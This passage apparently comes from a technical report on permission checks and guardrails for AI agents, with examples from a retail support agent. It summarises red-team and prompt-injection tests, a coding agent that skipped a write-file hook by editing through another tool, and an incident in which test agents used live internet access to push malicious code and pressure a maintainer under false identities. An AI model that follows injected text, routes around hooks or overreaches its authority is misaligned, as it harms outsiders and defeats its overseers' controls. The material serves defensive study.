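| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89.0%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is good evidence of fatigue. Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%.

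The comparison probably understates how well people protect their own work. The testers were using someone else's code, and a mistake would have had no consequences for them. They also knew they were taking part in a study, though not what it measured, and some may have assumed the environment was safe. The dangerous commands were obvious, so the 89% shows how well the classifier recognises danger but is little evidence of how well it judges consent, a harder question that caused most of the misses in March. Anthropic also does not report a false-denial rate for these sessions.

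A second comparison used real sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often serious harm occurs in ordinary use.

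### Red-team and injection tests

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which improved the classifier mainly by giving it more information about the project, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks it had not shared. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both groups, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

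The result on the secret attacks is the stronger evidence, because Anthropic couldn't tune the classifier to them. If the original miss rate on that set was also 12%, it fell to nearly 8%. These attacks were more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes, so neither figure estimates the miss rate in daily use.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, against prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with and without each agent's automatic reviewer.

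| Agent's model | Attacks that succeeded without the reviewer | Attacks that succeeded with the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The 0% is weak evidence about auto mode, since the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. The Codex figures are better evidence that a reviewing model can stop injections, because the Codex reviewer had attacks to block. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the test doesn't measure how well auto mode would withstand attacks developed against it. Both companies have since released newer models, and OpenAI updated its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

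The programmer Simon Willison accepted Anthropic's argument about approval fatigue but noted that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wanted more independent confirmation of the injection result and preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

### Independent tests

Two groups have tested auto mode independently, and both chose cases that are difficult for it. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) used deliberately ambiguous requests and examined 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked, including some edits to project files, which skip the classifier. They ran the test in April, before Anthropic's later improvements, and ordinary requests are rarely so ambiguous. But the result fits Anthropic's own finding that consent is the classifier's weak point.

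*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines a different problem: a command's text may not reveal what it does. Suppose a user asks an agent to remove temporary files with the command `make clean`. The project's own build file defines what "clean" means, so the command could delete only temporary files in one project but the source code in another. A classifier that reads only the command can't distinguish the two cases.

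Wu and colleagues wrote 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command started a destructive program. Each had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless program. Under auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and auto mode blocked the command in 3.9% of the safe versions. The tests used GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier instead of an Anthropic model, so the rates may differ in the normal product.

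They then replaced the classifier with their own system, Caper. It runs the command in an isolated copy of the project, records which files change, and gives a model a short report of the effects. If the model rejects them, Caper restores the earlier state. With the same agent and judging model, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%, and false blocks fell to 2.0%.

Caper's own approver shows why the report helped. Outside Claude Code, Wu and colleagues gave the same model different information about each command:

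| What the model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with the model's own prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without a report of the observed effects, the model could reduce harm only by also blocking most of the harmless commands. A weaker model also blocked far fewer harmless commands once it had the report, but it allowed more harm. The tests did not include an attacker who knew about Caper, and a program could behave differently if it detects that it is running in the isolated copy.

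A trial run also works only for effects the system can reverse, so the retailer can't try out a refund or an email this way. It can still give a model observed facts, such as whether the warehouse has received the returned item.

### Google's semantic governance policies

Google's semantic governance policies, which were in preview in November 2026, apply model judgement to business agents. Google Cloud describes two checks that each proposed tool call must pass. One compares the call with the user's request, and the other compares it with rules that the organisation has written in plain English. The check against the user's request is on by default, but an administrator can turn it off.

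A gateway intercepts the model's response before the agent receives it. It sends the proposed call, the conversation, the list of tools and the written rules to a judging model. If the judge rejects the call, the gateway replaces it with a denial message that the agent can use to explain the problem to the user.

In Google's example of a finance agent, one rule allows unreleased quarterly results to go only to company addresses (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*).

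| Proposed call | Verdict | Check that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Email the results to the company's controller | Allow | Both checks pass |
| Email them to an outside investor | Deny | The written rule |
| Delete draft forecasts, as hidden text in a document instructs | Deny | The intent check |

Cedar could enforce part of this rule by restricting which addresses can receive the email. But checking whether the email contains unreleased results, however they are phrased, needs a model because Cedar can't do it.

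Another of Google's examples is a rule against automatic refunds above $75. A model adds nothing useful here, because a policy engine can compare two numbers without error. AWS also lets administrators write rules in English, but it translates them into Cedar and checks the result with automated reasoning before enforcing it. If the translation is wrong, an administrator can find the mistake in the Cedar code and correct it once. Google's judge interprets the English rule on every call and could misread it on any of them.

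Deepti Sehrawat, a Google engineer whom Pogorelec quotes, says that verdicts may vary and advises organisations to review them in a trial mode first. Sehrawat also advises putting any fact that a rule depends on, such as the date of the earnings release, in the agent's instructions. Because the judge doesn't examine streamed responses, Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* requires the agent to call its model without streaming. A developer who later turns streaming on to make the agent feel faster could remove the check.

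Google presents the policies as an addition to ordinary access control. A call that the judge approves must still pass the other controls, so a mistaken approval does not give the agent access that those controls deny.

### The same operation with and without permission

The misses in March suggest that recognising danger and recognising permission are different abilities. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the second directly in *Same Operation, Different Permission*. Their benchmark, AuthorizationPairs, has fifty scenarios from areas such as payments, medical records and software. Each scenario has four versions that request the same operation with the same arguments and differ only in the evidence of permission. The operation is lawful in two versions and forbidden in the other two.

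One scenario concerns a $75 refund. In a lawful version, an employee called Leah has an active delegation that permits refunds of up to $100. In a forbidden version, someone might have withdrawn the delegation. A reviewer that always allows refunds or always blocks them gets half of the versions wrong.

Three people with experience in security labelled all 200 versions independently. They agreed on 186 and settled the rest by discussion. The test used 40 scenarios, with 80 lawful and 80 forbidden inputs. An operation ran only if the reviewer answered "allow". It ran in a local test environment, and separate checks confirmed the effect.

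Jing and colleagues tested eight set-ups: three general models with a written authorisation policy, four guardrails that accept a policy of the user's choice, and Qwen3Guard, a content-safety model with fixed categories of harmful material.

| Set-up | Forbidden operations allowed, of 80 | Lawful operations completed, of 80 | Unusable answers, of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning | 0 | 80 | 0 |
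| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 | 65 | 0 |
| NeMo self-check | 14 | 72 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian | 17 | 69 | 0 |
| PolicyGuard | 47 | 46 | 67 |
| Nemotron | 58 | 76 | 12 |
| Qwen3Guard | 72 | 80 | 0 |

Qwen3Guard allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations because it checks for harmful content, and a refund contains none, whether or not the person requesting it has permission. Jing and colleagues included the model to show this difference between content safety and authorisation, and the result isn't a criticism of how it does its intended job. Anyone who puts a content-safety filter in front of an agent and treats a pass as authorisation risks allowing forbidden operations.

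The two perfect scores show that a model can apply a written permission rule to written evidence. But the test gave each reviewer the policy and all the relevant evidence, and the evidence was true. In the retailer's system, somebody would first have to find Leah's delegation and check that it was genuine. The test also covered only single decisions, with no attacker trying to mislead the reviewer.

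### Blocks that come from unreadable answers

A fault can make a reviewer look safe. In a further experiment, Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B for a structured answer that listed the policy's requirements and the evidence for each. It allowed none of the 80 forbidden operations, but it correctly denied only 22 of them. For the other 58, its answer broke the required format, so the software couldn't read it and blocked the operation by default. The same fault blocked 67 lawful operations, and only ten lawful operations went through.

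Jing and colleagues then forced the model to follow the format, without changing the instructions, and every answer became readable. The model still allowed no forbidden operations, and lawful completions rose from 10 to 71. A retailer that counted only blocked attacks would have seen no difference between the two versions. The retailer should therefore record unreadable answers separately from denials, and test legitimate refunds as well as forbidden ones.

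A better total can also hide new mistakes. The same model had completed 60 lawful operations when asked for a simple verdict instead. The corrected structured version completed 13 that the simple version had blocked, but it blocked two that the simple version had allowed, including Leah's $75 refund. Jing and colleagues recommend choosing a set of lawful requests that must always succeed and checking each one after every change to a guardrail.

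The answers also varied between runs. Qwen3.5-9B gave simple verdicts on the same inputs three times, with some randomness in its output, as in ordinary use. It completed 57, 41 and 71 lawful operations, and allowed 3, 0 and 14 forbidden ones. The larger Qwen3.5-27B varied much less, completing 73 or 74 lawful operations and allowing at most two forbidden ones.

### Adding a second reviewer

In the other half of the benchmark, models decided whether a policy allowed a request, as a policy engine would. Jing and colleagues took requests and formal policies from public examples for two engines, Cedar and OpenFGA, and used the engines' decisions as the correct answers. The test set contained 767 permitted and 448 forbidden requests. They also calculated what would happen if several reviewers all had to approve a request.

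| Reviewers who must approve | Wrong approvals, of 448 | Lawful requests approved, of 767 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 757 |
| Safeguard | 12 | 588 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 | 656 |
| Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 648 |
| Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard | 0 | 586 |
| All three | 0 | 502 |

Adding Safeguard to Qwen3.5-27B removed the one wrong approval and vetoed 171 lawful requests. Five of those vetoes came from answers that the software couldn't use. Let π be the share of requests that are forbidden. The second reviewer is worth adding if a wrong approval costs more than

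((1 − π)/π) × (171/767) / (1/448)

times as much as a false denial. With the test's own mix of requests, that comes to 171 times. If one request in 1,000 were forbidden, it would be about 100,000 times. The estimate is rough because it depends on a single wrong approval, but it shows how quickly an extra veto becomes expensive when most requests are legitimate.

The retailer would do better to replace the weak Qwen3.5-9B with Qwen3.5-27B than to keep both. Adding Qwen3.5-27B to Qwen3.5-9B removed 260 of 261 wrong approvals and lost only eight lawful requests, but Qwen3.5-27B alone made the same single wrong approval and accepted 109 more lawful requests than the pair.

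The effect of adding a reviewer also depends on how the verdicts are combined. In this test any one reviewer could block a request, and under that rule an extra reviewer reduces wrong approvals but adds false denials. Auto mode blocks a request only when both of its stages block it, so its second stage has the opposite effect.

### When to use a model and when to use a rule

A policy engine is the better choice for any requirement that a rule can express, and its answers don't vary between runs. Even the best model in Jing and colleagues' test made eleven mistakes in 1,215 decisions that the engines make correctly by definition, and it wrote about 2,900 tokens per decision. Its only wrong approval let a user view a folder because he owned a document inside it, although the policy gave him no access to the folder.

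The argument for model judgement is strongest where nobody can write the rule in advance. A coding agent may run thousands of different commands, and whether each is acceptable depends on what the user asked for. In one incident Anthropic describes, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data and the agent tried to grant full administrative control. Auto mode detected the mismatch. An administrator could have forbidden that role beforehand, but not every role that might be too broad for some future request.

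The harm a wrong verdict can do depends on how the system combines verdicts with rules. When no rule covers a shell command, auto mode runs it if the model approves, so a wrong approval gives the agent access that no rule granted. Google's judge can only remove access. Google's design is clearly better for the support agent, because the retailer can write most of the rules it needs. Auto mode suits coding better, because a coding agent limited to a fixed list of commands could do too little to be useful, but it needs a sandbox or restricted credentials to limit the damage from a wrong approval.

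The retailer could use a model to judge whether the customer deserves the refund, which no gateway rule can test. The model needs the customer's claim, which comes from a ticket that may contain an injection. The retailer can reduce the risk by also supplying the delivery record, return status and refund policy, and by asking specific questions about them, since typed answers and fixed rules blocked fewer legitimate tasks in MetaPermit's tests than a bare verdict did. The model should only be able to refer a refund to a manager, never to raise the $500 limit.

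## Which harmful calls pass both checks?

Some harmful calls will still go through even if the retailer has written narrow rules, attached its detectors to the right fields and tested that everything works. Better rules can stop the ones that result from missing scores, unexamined fields or harmful sequences of permitted calls. Other failures are harder to fix in the policy, because the engine either never receives the call or returns the correct decision for the facts it has.

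| Why the call goes through | Example for the support agent | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| It never reaches the gateway | A script with the database password records a refund directly | Remove the other route |
| The party being judged supplies the facts | The model writes that the item arrived damaged | Read the fact from a record the model can't write |
| It is in scope but serves the wrong person | A customer lies and gets a $400 refund | Compare the claim with the retailer's records, and cap the loss |
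| The agent has access that nobody meant it to use | The agent emails a courier and makes promises in the retailer's name | Remove the access, and monitor what remains |

### Another route to the same effect

In DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails* (October 2026), the developer Markus Eisele describes a harmless case of an unchecked route. Eisele wanted the coding agent Bob Shell to change one part of a web application and its test, but not the application's configuration file. To enforce this, Eisele wrote a hook, a small program that runs before a tool and can block it, and attached it to the `write_file` tool. The agent made both edits with a different tool, `apply_diff`, so the hook never ran.

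Eisele wanted both edits, and the test passed. Only the list of tool calls showed that the agent could have changed the configuration file in the same way.

Closing the gap took several attempts. Eisele attached the hook to four editing tools, but it blocked a permitted edit because the arguments weren't where the documentation placed them. The hook also had to check where links lead, and shell commands still bypass it.

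Eisele concludes that developers should also test what changed on disk. This test detects edits made with any tool, but only after they happen. That is good enough for a coding project, where developers can undo unwanted changes. The retailer can't easily take back a refund, but every night it could compare the payment provider's list of refunds with the gateway's log to find any that have no matching "allow" and so came by another route.

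Permitting one command can also allow other actions, as with `make clean`. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) point out in *Authority Is Not a String* that permission to run a project's tests likewise covers whatever the project's code does.

### Rules that exist only as text

A rule in an instruction file, like a limit in the system prompt, has no enforcement point. Developers often put security rules in `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions for Claude Code. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, collected 481 such public files and used a model to find 870 security rules in them. Claude Code's built-in controls could fully enforce only about 4% to 16% of these rules, depending on how closely the control had to match the rule.

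A deny rule can enforce "Never run `npm publish`" but not "Never put customer secrets in logs", because the control would have to recognise a secret. Both instructions look the same in the file, and the developer gets no sign that the second still needs enforcement. Yan's search found about two thirds of the security rules in a sample of complete files, so the percentages apply only to the rules it found.

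*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared a written rule with an enforced gate. The rules file had 278 words, plus one rule for the boundary under test. Three coding agents worked on small programming tasks with their permission prompts switched off. Some tasks tempted the agent to use a forbidden address, take a destructive shortcut or follow a planted instruction. In two of the three set-ups, a gate checked each request against a fixed list and blocked the forbidden ones.

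| Set-up | Runs | Runs with a forbidden request | Runs in which it reached the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules file, with the gate | 45 | 3 | 0 |
| Rules file, with the gate | 45 | 2 | 0 |
| Unrelated file, no gate | 45 | 7 | 7 |

In the third set-up, the service itself refused the request in three of the seven runs. All five attempts behind the gate came from one agent, OpenCode with a DeepSeek model.

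The difference between three attempts and two is far too small to show whether the rules file helped. Each set-up had only 15 runs per type of temptation, below the 20 that Dhuri had required in advance for a verdict. A mistake in the script also put the gate in front of every run with the rules file and every run with no file, so the study can't show what the rules file would have achieved alone. One result suggests that the file had some effect. In all five runs without it, OpenCode used an access token it had found. With the file, no such token reached the service, although the gate had to block one attempt.

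The gate's perfect record is better evidence, but it is also expected when a fixed list is applied to requests on that list. The gate didn't cover Dhuri's fourth temptation, a planted software package, and the agent added that package in one of the 45 runs.

The effect of written rules also varies by model. One line in Dhuri's file required a special key for any operation that might run twice. OpenAI's Codex applied this rule to operations the tasks hadn't mentioned, and its code's pass rate on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other agents lost less than 2.5 points. Dhuri recommends using the file to explain what the team wants and a gate to enforce the limits. This is sensible, though the study is too small to prove it.

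### Facts from the party being judged

A rule can fail even when it is enforced perfectly if it relies on information supplied by the party it restricts. For example, an MCP server attaches hints to its own tools, such as `readOnlyHint` for a tool that changes nothing and `destructiveHint` for one that may delete data. The protocol's specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) requires client software to treat these hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The reason, according to a post on the protocol's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), is that a server can mark a tool as read-only and then delete the user's files.

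By default, the client should assume that a tool without hints can change data, destroy data and contact outside systems. A server therefore gains nothing by leaving the hints out, but it may gain access by falsely marking a tool as harmless.

The retailer's policy can let any server's `destructiveHint` add an approval step, because a false warning only causes delay. It should let `readOnlyHint` remove an approval step only for servers the retailer runs itself or has good reason to trust. The blog post similarly treats hints as one input to a policy engine that also checks other signals, but relies on network controls and sandboxes for guarantees.

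The agent's stated purpose has the same weakness as the order date in AWS's late-refund rule, because the model writes both. If the retailer allowed larger refunds for items "damaged in transit", a customer could raise the limit by claiming damage, and an injection could raise it by making the model write that claim.

*AGATE* (2026), which describes a defence for agents, includes a refund test of this kind. The agent was supposed to process two refunds if the user had given standing approval, and otherwise ask. An attacker controlled the agent's memory file, which falsely recorded that the user had approved such refunds indefinitely. AGATE denied the refund tool when its policy did not permit it. If the policy already permits the tool, that check does not help, and the defence has to examine where the arguments came from.

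As a remedy, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) proposes in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* that no part of a policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly or before deployment. Otherwise, an injection that corrupts a call could also corrupt the rule used to check it. This requirement would exclude ToolFence, ActGov and most other designs in which a model drafts permissions. It is stricter than necessary, because a model's output can't widen access if the system uses it only to narrow fixed rules.

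A more practical test is for the retailer to ask who can write each policy input. If the model, the ticket's author or an outside tool provider can, a rule should use that input only to deny a call or send it for review.

### A permitted refund to the wrong person

Suppose a customer buys a $400 coffee machine, receives it, and then claims in a ticket that it never arrived. The agent treats the claim as true and proposes a refund. The employee is trained and has the right role, the amount is below $500, and the order belongs to the ticket's author. The injection detector returns 0 because the ticket contains a false statement but no instructions. The retailer loses $400 even though every check worked correctly.

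No threshold would help, because an honest customer whose parcel went missing would write much the same ticket. A human employee who relied on the ticket alone would make the same mistake.

Mellafe Zuvic studies a related case in which the attacker's account appears among the call's arguments. Public versions of three agent toolkits (LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit) let a developer choose which tools the agent gets, but by default none of them compared the values in each call with a policy before running it. In a demonstration with simulated payments, LangChain ran a call that redirected a merchant's income to an attacker's account. The tool was permitted and the account number had the right format.

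Mellafe Zuvic's control, ScopeGate, denied the same call because the account wasn't on a list that the merchant keeps. It also denied all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that could read the reasons for earlier denials. It allowed all ten legitimate calls in the test, but ten are too few to show that false denials are rare. A control that wrongly denied 10% of legitimate calls would still have a 35% chance of allowing all ten.

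A list of approved accounts doesn't stop the lying customer, who has a real account and a real order. The retailer needs a record that can help check the claim, such as the courier's proof of delivery or the warehouse's record of a return. A rule could deny refunds for missing parcels when the courier has a signature, and send those cases to a manager. Where no record settles the claim, the retailer can only limit the loss by capping each refund and each customer's total.

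Separating the agent that reads untrusted text from the agent that can act on it can also reduce in-scope misuse. CapScope, a system by Bouras and colleagues, does this for coding. In their opening example, one agent runs a project's tests and another edits its source code. The test results contain a planted instruction to change an ordinary source file. A single policy for the whole task would have to permit this edit because the task is to repair the code. CapScope blocks it because the agent that read the instruction may only run tests.

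| Set-up | Runs in which the injected action happened, of 75 | Repairs completed, of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Three simpler set-ups, with no limits or one policy for all agents | 33 to 47 | 68 to 72 |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 |

The test covered only five repair tasks, but the reduction was large, and few or no repairs were lost. Bouras and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can still use an injection to misuse any power held by the agent that reads it.

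This separation would help the support agent less. The retailer could let one agent read tickets and another make refunds, but the first would still have to pass on an order number and a reason. A ticket about a delivery date could no longer trigger a refund directly, but the second agent would still receive the false claim about the coffee machine unchanged.

### More access than anyone intended

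An agent can also do harm with no attacker involved. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, found that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs, with seven models, of a security challenge set in a simulated network. In ten of the runs, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

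Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

The agents reached outsiders through internet access that AISI had deliberately opened so that they could download tools. They didn't break out of their sandbox, and nobody had told them not to use the access against outsiders. In some runs, an error in the task description made the agent believe that no permitted solution existed. Agents also targeted outsiders in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the error doesn't fully explain their behaviour.

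Bhushan (2026) calls this an authority failure in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, as opposed to a containment failure, where an agent defeats a security control. An access rule can't detect an authority failure if it allows access to the whole internet when the team intends the agent only to "download tools".

The incident shows the danger of overly broad scope, but it is not a test of guardrails. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure what the models could do, and it doesn't report whether those filters would have stopped the actions. It also warns that the events were few and the conditions unusual. The events weren't independent either, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI can't yet say how far the agents understood that they were affecting the real world.

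In response, AISI is adding detailed network controls to these tests, which its other tests already had, and will require a reason for each grant of internet access. It is also introducing monitoring that can block actions during a run. In July, general security monitoring alerted staff only after data had left the system, although they then stopped all the runs within an hour.

Telling the agent the limits of its authority also helps. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the models that approve commands in coding agents on harmless requests that left those limits unclear. These models missed 77 of 83 out-of-scope actions in Codex and 26 of 33 in Qwen Code. After the researchers stated the limits explicitly, no agent proposed an out-of-scope command.

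The improvement is striking, but the conditions were ideal. The limits came from the test's own answer key, so the statements were complete and correct, and no attacker was present. A retailer that writes "email customers only about their own orders" will probably leave something out. The retailer should still give the agent the statement to prevent honest mistakes, but it should also replace `send_email` with `reply_to_ticket`.

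### When both checks miss the same calls

People often justify a second check by multiplying miss rates. If two checks each miss 10% of harmful calls and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 10% × 10% = 1%. If they miss exactly the same calls, both miss 10%, and the second check adds nothing. For miss rates *p* and *q*, the share that passes both is

*pq* + φ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)),

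where φ is the correlation between the two checks' misses. With *p* and *q* both at 10%, this equals 1% plus 9% times φ.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured this on 560 agent actions that a check should have blocked. One check was a set of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both in the test |
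|---|---|---|---|
| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Text patterns and one model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The second judge therefore caught only about half of what the first judge missed, which corresponds to a φ of about 0.43. Choosing judges from different companies gave no clear improvement. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that different models make similar mistakes, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. So the retailer should expect a second model to help less than multiplying the two models' miss rates would suggest.

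The text patterns did better because they fail for different reasons, but an independent check can still be weak. The patterns missed about 6% on the two collections of test actions that their developers had used to tune or correct them, and 52.9% on a third collection from an unfamiliar field. Yang found no sign of a connection between the patterns and the judges in this sample, but that doesn't prove they are fully independent.

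A check's miss rate on its own is a poor guide to how much it adds to other checks. An extra set of patterns for cloud systems reduced the pattern check's misses from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting cases sent to a person as misses. When combined with any three of the judges, the extra patterns stopped no additional cases, because the judges already caught them. The retailer should run every test attack through all of its checks and count the attacks that pass every one.

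Yang used a fixed set of actions, but attackers who adapt to a guardrail succeed more often than results on fixed test sets suggest. An attacker who knows both checks will look for calls that both miss. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) describes it as an open question whether the protections around agents fail independently enough to provide real assurance.

Scope rules and injection detectors test different things, so many of their mistakes should be unrelated. But both miss the lying customer every time. Suppose each check misses 100 of 1,000 harmful refund requests, and 50 of those are lies that both miss. Each check also misses 50 of the other 950 requests, and if those mistakes are independent, both miss about three of the same ones. About 53 requests then pass both checks, or 5.3%, compared with 1% if all the mistakes were independent.

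A better detector would hardly change this. If it missed half as many of the other 950 requests, about 51 harmful refunds would still go through. A check against delivery records that exposed half the lies would reduce the number to about 28.
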